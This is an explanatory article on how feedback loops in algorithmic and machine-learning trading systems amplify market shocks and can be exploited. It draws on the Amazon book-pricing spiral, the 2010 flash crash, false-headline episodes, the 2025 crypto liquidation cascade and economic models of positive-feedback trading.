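# How machine-learning systems that react to markets and other feedback can amplify shocks and be exploited

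## How does a model's reaction become its own next input?

Many programs respond to signals that their own actions change. A trading program buys because a price has risen, and its buying pushes the price up further. A navigation app sends drivers down an empty road, and the road fills. This is called a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its later input. Feedback is often useful, and engineers often add it on purpose. But a program that reacts too strongly inside a loop can turn a small disturbance into a large one, and anyone who can foresee the reaction may be able to trigger it and profit. Machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer, now work inside many such loops. The basic failure predates these systems, and one of the simplest recorded cases involved no learning.

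In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. When the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to buy a copy, it found used ones from $35.54 and new ones from $1,730,045.91, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). He worked out the pattern by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. On 18 April, the more expensive copy was priced at $23,698,655.93.

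Each rule makes some sense alone. Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while bordeebook probably didn't have it, relied on its better customer ratings, and needed a margin to buy the copy elsewhere if an order came in. Neither seller answered questions from the press, so the motives remain guesses. Multiplying the two factors, 0.9983 and 1.270589, gives about 1.268, so every full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. Nobody recorded the starting price, but from an ordinary $100 it takes about 52 rounds to reach the peak, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen's figures are consistent with that pace. The first prices he saw and the peak are ten rounds apart, and according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), he watched the prices from 8 to 18 April.

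Given profnath's rule, the spiral would have started with any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17%. So this wasn't a matter of somebody choosing a slightly greedy number, and neither seller could have found the danger by checking its own rule. A price ceiling would have stopped it. The head of a company that sells pricing software told CNN that leaving one out was "a very basic mistake". On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, exactly as the multiplier required. The following Monday a new copy cost $976.98 and Eisen thought that the climb had resumed. (At the old rate of one round a day it should have got to only about $560, so something about the rules or their timing had probably changed.)

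### Loop gain

Loop gain, written *g*, is the size of the change that comes back after one trip round the loop, divided by the size of the change that started it. For the booksellers pricing the fly book, *g* was 1.268, so a dollar added to either price came back as an increase of about $1.27.

Suppose that *g* lies between 0 and 1. A shock of size 1 returns as *g*, that echo returns as *g*², and so on, and the total is

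1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

At *g* = 0.5 the loop doubles the original shock, at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and at 0.99 by a hundred. From 1 upwards the sum has no limit, because each echo is at least as large as the one before. The multiplier rises more steeply as *g* approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it from 2 to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.95, half as big a step, raises it from 10 to 20. A system with a fairly high loop gain can therefore work tolerably for years and then go badly wrong after a seemingly minor change.

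Reinforcing feedback can't move a real price without limit. Åström and Murray, in their textbook on feedback systems, note that such feedback usually saturates, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls at the loudest volume the equipment can produce. In markets, traders run out of money or bargain hunters step in. The fly book's price apparently stopped rising because a person looked at the listing.

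The feedback described so far is positive, meaning that it pushes in the direction of the original change. Negative feedback pushes against the change, as when a room cools and a thermostat turns on the heater to warm it again. A system whose output returns to it is called a *closed loop*, and the same system with that connection cut is called an *open loop*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies these terms to automated decisions about people and points out that the closed loop can have better properties than the open one. Finding a loop therefore doesn't prove that a system is defective; to judge that, one has to know the loop's sign, gain and delay.

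The usual way to test a trading model is to run it on recorded prices. This is an open-loop test, because the model's orders can't change those prices. A model that forecasts well in this test may forecast badly once the loop is closed and its own orders affect the prices it is trying to forecast.

### Where the loop closes in a market

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell at each price. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and researchers often use the midpoint between them, the mid-price, as "the price". Suppose the bid is $10.00 and sellers offer 1,000 shares at each of $10.01, $10.02, $10.03 and so on. A program that buys 2,000 shares at once takes everything at the first two prices. The ask is now $10.03, and the mid-price has risen by one cent, which is the order's price impact. Liquidity is how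 much one can trade without moving the price much, and in this book it is 2,000 shares for each one-cent move.

Suppose the program is what economists call a positive-feedback trader, which buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. It buys 1,000 shares for every cent that the mid-price rises. If that order lifts the price by another half a cent, the loop gain is 0.5. If half the sellers then withdraw, leaving 500 shares at each price, the same order moves the price by a full cent and the loop gain rises to 1, even though the program hasn't changed. Adding a second identical program to the original order book would have the same effect. Real order books refill after a trade, so these figures lean towards the worst case, but they show that a trading program's loop gain can't be calculated from its code alone, because it also depends on the market.

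Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure something close to loop gain in a real market. They studied some 24 million changes in the mid-price of a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index (a contract to buy or sell the index at a later date) from 1998 to 2010. Their statistical model, known as a Hawkes process, treats each price change as triggered either by something outside the market, such as news, or by an earlier price change. The average number of changes that each change directly triggers is the branching ratio, *n*. As before, one outside event leads to *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = *n*/(1 − *n*) further changes, so *n* is also the share of all changes that come from inside the market. They estimated that share at about 30% in 1998 and more than 70% from 2007 on. By those estimates, a piece of news that would have produced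 about 1.4 price changes in 1998, including the first, produced more than three from 2007 on.

These estimates are somewhat doubtful. The model counts price changes but ignores their size and direction, so a price that moves back and forth between two values scores as high as one that collapses. It also assumes that outside events arrive at a steady rate within each window of ten to thirty minutes. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) fits the same kind of model to the Chicago exchange's data feed and estimates *n* at about 0.8, with a typical reaction time of 167 millionths of a second, but warns that the estimate is too high if the rate of outside events varies. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) raises another problem. If a market is mostly calm but has short bursts in which *n* is 1.35, a fit that assumes a constant *n* can return a value just below 1. *n* then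 appears to stay close to 1, when it is usually well below 1 and occasionally above it. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) describes the matter as a continuing debate.

A large part of very short-term price movement is probably a response to earlier price movement. The exact figure is much less certain, as is the claim that markets' loop gain has moved steadily closer to 1. If the bursts are real, the average loop gain is the wrong thing to watch, whatever its value.

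### What "second-order" means

People sometimes call systems of this kind second-order, but the term has no settled technical meaning for machine-learning systems and is also used in other ways. Miessler (2017), in *First and Second Order Chaos*, relays a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens* between chaotic systems that forecasts don't affect, such as the weather, and second-order ones that respond to predictions about them, such as stocks and politics. Holzer and Millo (2004), in *From Risks to Second-order Dangers in Financial Markets*, use the term for the unintended consequences of risk-management systems. To specialists in training neural networks, it would suggest a method that uses the curvature of the error.

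The useful sense here is the control engineer's. Åström and Murray take a weight on a spring. Its position alone doesn't determine where it will be a moment later, because it might be on the way up or on the way down, so one needs the velocity as well. In the same spirit, a second-order system responds to how its input is changing, and its next state depends on at least two past values. The simplest trend-following rule is an example:

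*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*) + *g* (*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t*−1)).

The next price equals the present price plus *g* times the latest change. The direction of the next step therefore depends on the previous price. From 101, the price rises if it was 100 before and falls if it was 102. Suppose the price starts at 100 and some news adds 1. With *g* = 0.5, it then goes to 101.5, then 101.75, and settles at 102. With *g* = 0.9, it goes to 101.9, then 102.71, and settles at 110. The news was worth one point in both cases, so the rest of the rise is overreaction, a response larger than the information in the input justifies.

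Being second-order is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to cause trouble. The booksellers' loop was first-order, since each price determined the next, but it still exploded. Dependence on past changes adds momentum, so the movement continues after its cause has gone.

### Late corrections

One might think that a program which pushes *against* errors would be safe. It often isn't, and the reason is delay. Let *x* be the distance from where a system ought to be, and let a program remove a fraction *k* of the error at each step. If it works from the current error, the rule is *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*), and even a clumsy *k* of 1.1 does well: an error of 100 becomes −10, then 1, then −0.1. Now let the measurement arrive one step late:

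*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*−1).

This rule, too, needs two past values. An error of 100 appears at step 0, with no error before it, and the rest follows (rounded):

| Step | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 | −120 |
| 4 | 44 | −44 | −109 |
| 5 | 32 | −32 | 23 |
| 6 | 23 | −6 | 143 |
| 7 | 17 | 14 | 118 |
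| 8 | 12 | 17 | −40 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | −169 |

At step 2 with *k* = 1.1, the error has almost gone, but the program is still using the old reading of 100 and subtracts another 110. The error shrinks slowly to zero under the weak correction, overshoots and then settles under the middle one, and swings wider each time under the strong one. To find the values of *k* that separate these behaviours, try a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = *r*ᵗ, which requires *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0. For *k* up to 0.25, the roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error dies away smoothly. Above 0.25, the roots are complex, so the error swings back and forth. The magnitude of the roots is √*k*, so the swings shrink when *k* is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. When *k* is exactly 1, they repeat every six steps.

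MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on electronic feedback, likewise explains in words that a strong correction that arrives late overcorrects, and that the system is unstable if the overcorrection is larger than the original error. Its worked example is an amplifier with three lags in a row, which becomes unstable when the amplification reaches 8. This is equivalent to the threshold of 1, because at the critical frequency each lag halves the signal and delays it by a sixth of a cycle. Together, the three lags cut the signal to an eighth and delay it by half a cycle, which turns a correction into a push in the wrong direction. Amplifying by 8 restores the push to full size. Delay can therefore turn a loop designed as negative feedback into positive feedback with a gain of 1.

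Coarse responses make feedback problems worse. Åström and Murray explain that a controller that can only be fully on or fully off tends to oscillate, because a tiny change in the error moves its output across the whole range. They also mention that a good thermostat switches the heater off a little before the room reaches the set temperature, to allow for the heat still on its way. A trading program that can only buy, hold or sell is also prone to oscillate to some extent, depending on the size of its orders, and many such programs make no similar allowance for effects that are still on their way.

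### What learning adds

Eisen recovered both booksellers' rules, to several decimal places, from a few days of web pages. It is hard to imagine doing the same with a trained model. In the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall describes deep learning as training neural networks on vast amounts of data. This produces a very large set of numbers that determine how the model reacts to a falling price, but no line of code states that reaction. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn the most reward. If chasing trends earned rewards during training, the program may chase trends, though nobody asked it to.

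LLM trading agents are the newest kind. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) adopts an existing definition of these agents as autonomous systems that use a language model's reasoning for trading tasks such as predicting the market or choosing a portfolio. Some place the trades themselves, while others only search for signals that might predict prices. Unlike older trading programs, they can process ordinary prose. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, lists the state kept from one decision to the next among an agent's basic parts. An agent that remembers earlier prices can easily be second-order in the sense above.

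Because nobody wrote the model's reaction down, designers have to measure it, and the result can be counterintuitive. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gave six general-purpose language models public prices and published news, and found that a bad headline did not make them sell. The evidence is thin, because the news experiments used only two models and one crash, in 2020. Still, a designer who assumed these agents would panic and sell would have guarded against the wrong risk.

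With a fixed multiplier, doubling the change always doubles the response. A trained network's multiplier can vary with the input. Training constrains the network's behaviour near its training data, but elsewhere the response to a slightly odd input may be tiny or enormous. For example, *g* might be 0.3 for the price moves of a normal week and well above 1 for a pattern that occurs once in five years. It might also be above 1 for a pattern that someone has constructed, such as an adversarial input, which is an input altered on purpose to get a wrong answer.

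Amplification also depends on how similarly different firms' models react. If ten funds each run a model that would contribute 0.08 to the loop gain, any one of them alone is close to harmless, with a multiplier of about 1.09. If all ten react in the same direction at once, the gains add up to 0.8 and the multiplier is 5. If half buy when the others sell, the effects cancel. Firms can also share a fixed rule, but models that learned from the same price history or are built on the same language model may end up alike without any firm copying another. Retraining can add another, slower loop when the next version of a model learns from outcomes that the previous version influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop.

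### Amplified, fooled or provoked

It can be hard to tell from a price chart whether a program amplified a shock, reacted to a false input, or was deliberately exploited.

Shocks can be amplified without anyone manipulating the market. Trading programs respond to accurate news and then to one another, and the price moves further than the news justified. *Fragility of Financial Markets* (Goldstein, Huang and Yang, 2025) defines fragility as this amplified reaction of prices to underlying shocks. One of the forces it lists is that investors learn from the price itself, which is reasonable, so amplification doesn't require anyone to be foolish. The usual example is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

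A program can be fooled without a feedback loop. If it sells 100 shares because of an invented report of fraud, it has made a mistake even if the sale doesn't affect the market. It hasn't necessarily overreacted, because the sale might have been the right size if the report had been true.

Provoking a program's reaction requires a trader with money at stake, who takes a position, moves the signal that the program follows, and closes the position at the price the reaction produces. The signal can be genuine, such as a real purchase that trend-followers imitate, but the trader must be able to predict the response. When Eisen and his friends found that they could forecast the booksellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, they started to think about how someone might exploit that.

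The failures can combine. A spoofer places orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. If a spoofer fools a program for profit on a day when the loop gain is high, the market amplifies the effect. But evidence of one failure is weak evidence of the others. A model that reacts to a fake headline in a laboratory may trade too little to move any price, and a crash that programs made worse may not have involved an attacker.

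## Which market shocks did automated reactions make worse?

Four market shocks between 2010 and 2025 are often cited as evidence that programs make shocks worse. Programs very probably worsened two of them, the US flash crash of 2010 and the collapse of crypto prices in October 2025. In the other two, prices jumped on false news, and it is less clear that the market overreacted. Nobody has established that machine learning drove any of the four. The programs whose workings are public followed fixed rules, as the booksellers' programs did, and many people were trading alongside them. No official inquiry up to October 2026 appears to have named a machine-learning model as the cause of a market shock.

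### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 and is ordinarily one of the easiest assets in the world to buy or sell. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, it fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of that by shortly after three o'clock. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces their summary.

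Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the company had sold on this scale before, it had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken over five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

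Pacing a sale by volume is a problem because volume doesn't show how many people want to own what is being sold. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. With too few outside buyers, they began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the rising volume by selling faster.

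A 9% limit sounds cautious, but it makes a feedback loop as soon as buyers resell. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, counting the first sale. Those *k* trades add *k* to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute. With *k* = 2, the loop gain is 0.18. With *k* = 12 it is 1.08, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. (These values of *k* are only for illustration, and the loop gain here concerns the pace of selling, not the price.)

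By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. In roughly the last half-second, sales of 1,100 contracts, worth about $58 million, pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or 1.2%. The final 6 points of that fall took five thousandths of a second and came from sales of about 400 contracts, all from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Stop orders are about the simplest form of positive-feedback trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard against this kind of fall. It stopped trading for five seconds, while people and programs could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the recovery.

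A separate crisis in individual shares began just as the E-mini was starting to recover. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares all day had programs that paused after a sharp price move, so that someone could check whether the data were wrong or a disaster had occurred. Pausing is sensible for any one firm, but when many firms paused or withdrew together, sell orders with no minimum price met only placeholder offers to buy, some at one cent, that nobody had expected to use. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close.

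The exchange objected to blaming Waddell & Reed for this, arguing that its order was small. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But share of volume is a poor measure here, because much of that volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly. A better objection is that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause came. It sold most of the remaining 40,000 or so under the same rule while prices were rising, because there were now buyers.

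*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses the trades of every E-mini account, more than 15,000 in all, from the day of the crash and the three days before. It counts as high-frequency traders the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders were not going to absorb the difference.

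The same study tested whether the fast programs behaved unusually that afternoon by measuring, second by second, how their holdings changed with the price. On ordinary days they tended to buy when the price had risen over the last few seconds and sell when it had fallen. During the crash this pattern didn't change by a statistically significant amount, although the pattern for slower market-making firms did. So the fast programs needn't have malfunctioned. They reacted to prices on Thursday as they had on Wednesday, when the reaction was tolerable, but the market now had almost no liquidity. This is the case from the previous section in which the loop gain rises although the program hasn't changed.

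The study covers only completed trades, so it can't show who cancelled offers to buy. The published version makes no causal claim from these correlations, but earlier drafts went further. In a draft of May 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in a draft of May 2014 they wrote that these traders had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else. The regulators' staff based part of their account on the first draft of this research, so the agreement between the two sources isn't independent confirmation.

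### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause it by spoofing. CFTC (2015) alleged that his program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for over two hours right before the plunge. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in a civil settlement he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, moving them whenever the market moved. It changed them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded. At their peak, the orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book.

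Sarao's spoofing is settled, but it is less clear that the crash depended on it, and the timing doesn't support the claim that it did. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., and the steep fall began at about 2:41. If his fake sell orders had been holding the price down, cancelling them should have let it rise. But two hours of fake selling may already have frightened off buyers. The authorities argued roughly this, saying that Sarao contributed to a lopsided order book, which in turn contributed to the loss of liquidity.

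Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft that shares its main title with Kirilenko's paper, checked that argument against the full record of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a heavy build-up of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, but across a variety of days, imbalances that deep in the order book had almost no relationship with later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and found that unsettled markets plus the Waddell & Reed sale were enough to explain it. They concede that nobody can now rule out that some firms' programs withdrew because of those deep orders, since researchers don't have the programs. For the same reason, nobody can rule out that one of the fast traders was using a learned model, though no evidence points to one.

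Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had started arriving later and later at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again rather than because of the pause, or both may have been needed. They call this finding preliminary in their draft. The regulators' staff didn't think that data delays were the main cause of the crash.

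### Two false headlines

On 23 April 2013, someone who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post went out at 1:08 p.m., according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*, and the Dow Jones share index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, just under 1%, before recovering within five minutes. According to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, the plunge lasted three minutes and briefly reduced the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. People ended the plunge by correcting the story. The Associated Press (2013) disowned the post at 1:12, and a White House spokesman said the president was fine.

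Rogow (2013), in the *Wall Street Journal*, described the first seller as a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Fast programs that follow price trends could then have joined in. This explanation is plausible and simple, since a keyword search needs no training. But regulators had not identified the firm that sold first, and Rogow's account relies on what programmers and traders thought had probably happened. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* also makes the more general point that causal claims are hard to support when the algorithms are secret and the event is this quick.

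Even if Rogow was right about the program, the market may not have overreacted to the false report. A 1% fall in share prices would have seemed a mild response if bombs really had gone off in the White House.

The second case was much larger. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were already falling because of new US tariffs when a false headline said President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. It spread on social media and then on financial television. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, and within minutes of the headline it was up as much as 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news, and the gain disappeared about as quickly.

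Two days after the false headline, Trump actually announced a 90-day tariff pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5% in a day. The jump on the false news was no bigger, which is some evidence against overreaction. The comparison is rough, because prices had fallen further in between and an announcement from the president is stronger news than a headline about what he is considering. By 2025 trading firms could have been using language models to read headlines, but the public record doesn't show which programs bought first, or whether programs mattered more than the many people reading the same headlines. A later section describes experiments with fabricated news, which can at least identify the model that made the mistake.

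### Forced selling on crypto exchanges

Of the four shocks, the one on 10 October 2025 has the clearest mechanism, because the rule that caused the damage was publicly known. Crypto exchanges let customers bet with borrowed money, and they close a position by force when the customer's own money is nearly gone, regardless of anyone's opinion of bitcoin. Suppose an exchange closes a $100 bitcoin position when only $1 of the customer's money is left. A customer who put up $10 is closed out after a 9% fall in the price, and one who put up $5 after a 4% fall. A 4% fall therefore makes the exchange sell the $5 customers' bitcoin, and if those sales push the price down by another 5% of its starting level, the exchange must sell the $10 customers' bitcoin too.

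Trump supplied the first push by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin went from above $120,000 earlier in the day to about $105,000, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from the exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting some 1.6 million traders. (That figure includes the borrowed part of each position, so the customers' own losses were a good deal smaller.)

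A second loop formed on Binance, the largest exchange. Customers could use USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, as security for their bets. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying near a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance valued the token at the price on its own market, the customers' security lost value and the exchange had to close more positions. Some exchanges also cut short winning bets when the losers' money couldn't cover them, which could suddenly leave a firm without protection it had paid for.

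The cascade ended without a market-wide halt, once the exchanges had closed the most weakly funded positions and buyers had come back. Machine-learning models may well have been trading that day, but they aren't needed to explain the forced sales.

### Thousands of much smaller crashes

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for smaller shocks than the four famous episodes. They counted an event whenever a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or roughly a dozen per trading day across all the shares they covered. The paper shows one crash and one spike that each lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

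Johnson and colleagues found that crashes and spikes lasting more than about a second had the spread of sizes usually seen in market data. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, and the researchers concluded that below this limit the market enters an "all-machine phase".

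The researchers explained the change with a simulation in which traders watch the last few price moves and each follow whichever of their strategies has done best recently. If traders look back *m* moves, the simulation has 2ᵐ⁺¹ distinct strategies, so at *m* = 3 there are 16. With 160 traders, an average of ten share each strategy, so they buy and sell together without planning to. The size of price swings then grows in proportion to the number of traders, so four times as many traders produce swings four times as large. When strategies outnumber traders, four times as many traders only double the swings. The researchers argued that fast programs have to be simple, which leaves them with few strategies and makes them crowd into the same ones.

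The count is useful, but its interpretation is much less certain because the data contain prices and no information about who traded. A person could not have reacted during an event lasting 25 milliseconds, but could have started it. One big order that takes every offer in a thin order book can move the price ten times in a row without anyone reacting, in which case there is no feedback loop. Golub, Keane and Poon argued for something like this in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), blaming US market rules and a type of order that lets the sender sweep through the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices on others. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events across several years and likewise found that liquidity plays the dominant role. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit, and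 that telling them apart might require data on who was trading.

### Automated trading on ordinary days

Automated trading can benefit investors outside of market shocks. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which in 2003 started to publish its best prices automatically, for a few shares at first and then for the rest. This made automated trading easier in some shares before others, so they could compare shares at the same date instead of just noting that automated trading and liquidity had both increased over the years. In large companies' shares, more automated trading narrowed the gap between the bid and the ask, so ordinary investors paid less to trade. For small companies the effect was unclear. Share prices were mostly rising at the time, and the study left open whether the benefit would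 last in a more turbulent market.

Some of the gains also go to the fastest traders, at the expense of slower ones. In the E-mini data for the three calm days, high-frequency traders did about 34% of the buying in which the buyer accepts a seller's standing offer. Among the last 100 contracts sold before the best offer moved up, their share was nearly 58%. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, this fits the idea that fast programs take offers that slower traders haven't yet had time to change.

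Chender (2018), in *Prop traders, HFTs do not make markets less stable*, reported CFTC research that attributed price swings to news and heightened volatility rather than to fast traders, though "heightened volatility" is largely another name for price swings. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) tested the question more precisely by examining the most extreme short price moves in individual shares. It found that high-frequency traders on average traded against the move, which dampens it. When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, however, the fast traders instead took liquidity out of the market on balance.

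## How can a trader profit by provoking systems that follow prices?

A trader who pushes a price up to make money has to sell afterwards, and selling pushes the price back down. Suppose each unit bought raises the price by 0.01 and each unit sold lowers it by 0.01. Buying 100 units raises the price by 1, so the trader pays an average of 0.5 above the starting price. Selling them brings the price back to where it started, again at an average of 0.5 above the starting price, so the trader earns nothing and loses money after fees.

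Positive-feedback traders buy because the price has risen. If they raise it by a further *k* before the trader sells, the sale takes the price from 1 + *k* down to *k*, at an average of *k* + 0.5, so the trader makes *k* per unit before costs. With *k* = 0.5, that profit totals 50. The trader needs to know only that the followers will react and roughly how strongly, not what the asset is worth.

The trader's profit of 50 comes from the followers' losses. The followers bought 50 units at an average of 1.25, which lifted the price from 1 to 1.5. Once the trader has sold, the price is 0.5, and the followers sell too because it has been falling. Their selling takes the price to 0, and they receive an average of 0.25, so they lose 1 on each unit and 50 in total. The trader can also profit from a fall in price by selling borrowed units first and buying them back after the followers have sold.

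*k* depends on the loop gain, *g*. If the followers react to their own purchases as well as to the trader's, their pushes add up to *g*/(1 − *g*), so *k* is 1 when *g* is 0.5 and 9 when *g* is 0.9. The most profitable market to provoke is therefore one close to instability. But prices often drift back after a big purchase. If nobody follows and the price slips from 1 to 0.6 before the sale, *k* is −0.4 and the trader loses 0.4 a unit. Followers who start selling at the first sign of a fall also spoil the trade, because their sales compete with the trader's.

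### Buying ahead of the followers

The best-known economic model of this behaviour starts from real news. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) argued that if less rational people buy when prices rise, an informed speculator may profit by buying before they do, and the speculator's purchase may prompt them to buy. Economists had usually assumed instead that well-informed speculators calm a market by trading against less rational people.

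Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model date by date. At date 0 the price is 0. At date 1, informed speculators learn that the asset is worth 10. Passive investors, who buy below what they think the asset is worth and sell above it, learn this at date 2. Feedback traders also place orders at date 2, sized according to how far the price rose between dates 0 and 1. At date 3 the asset pays 10 on average, but the amount is uncertain, so betting on it in either direction carries some risk.

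Suppose passive investors want one more unit for every point the price is below their estimate, and feedback traders want half a unit for every point the price rose. Without speculators, nobody who trades at date 1 has heard the news, and the price stays at 0. At date 2 the feedback traders therefore have no earlier rise to respond to, and the price goes to 10, its correct value.

With speculators, the price must be the same at dates 1 and 2. They learn nothing new in between, so if they expected a higher price at date 2, they would buy at date 1 until the gap closed. Call this price *p*. At date 2 the feedback traders want 0.5*p* units. Everyone else wants 10 − *p*, because by then the speculators and the passive investors know the same things and behave alike. For every buyer there has to be a seller, so

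0.5*p* + 10 − *p* = 0,

which gives *p* = 20. Arnold and Brunner's general formula gives the same result. It is also the multiplier 1/(1 − *g*) again, where the loop gain is the feedback traders' slope divided by the passive investors' slope. With a feedback slope of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the price would go to 100.

| Date | What happens | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
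| 0 | No news yet | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Speculators learn the news | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | Passive investors learn it; feedback traders respond to the last price change | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | The asset pays out | 10 on average | 10 on average |

The speculators know that the asset is worth 10, but they buy at 20 because they can sell at 20 a moment later. In this version of the model, any number of speculators, even a few, doubles the response to the news.

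The speculators don't make money on the rise, though. They buy at 20 and sell at 20, since competition among them has already used up the gain. The feedback traders end up with 10 units that cost 20 each and pay 10 on average, an expected loss of 100. The speculators and passive investors on the other side collect that money, but only by betting against an asset whose payout is uncertain. The model therefore explains why informed people would add to a swing, but it doesn't show that they get the easy profit the lone trader made in the first example. To keep the profit from the rise, a trader has to be large enough to move the price and have no rivals doing the same thing.

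The result also depends heavily on timing. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payout, with no further news, and let the feedback traders respond only to the most recent price change. In this version, speculators make the market calmer. Without them, the price goes from 0 to 10 and then overshoots to 15, whereas with them it stops at 10. The speculators can sell to the feedback traders at date 2 and buy back at date 3, before the uncertain payout, so they take no risk and need no premium.

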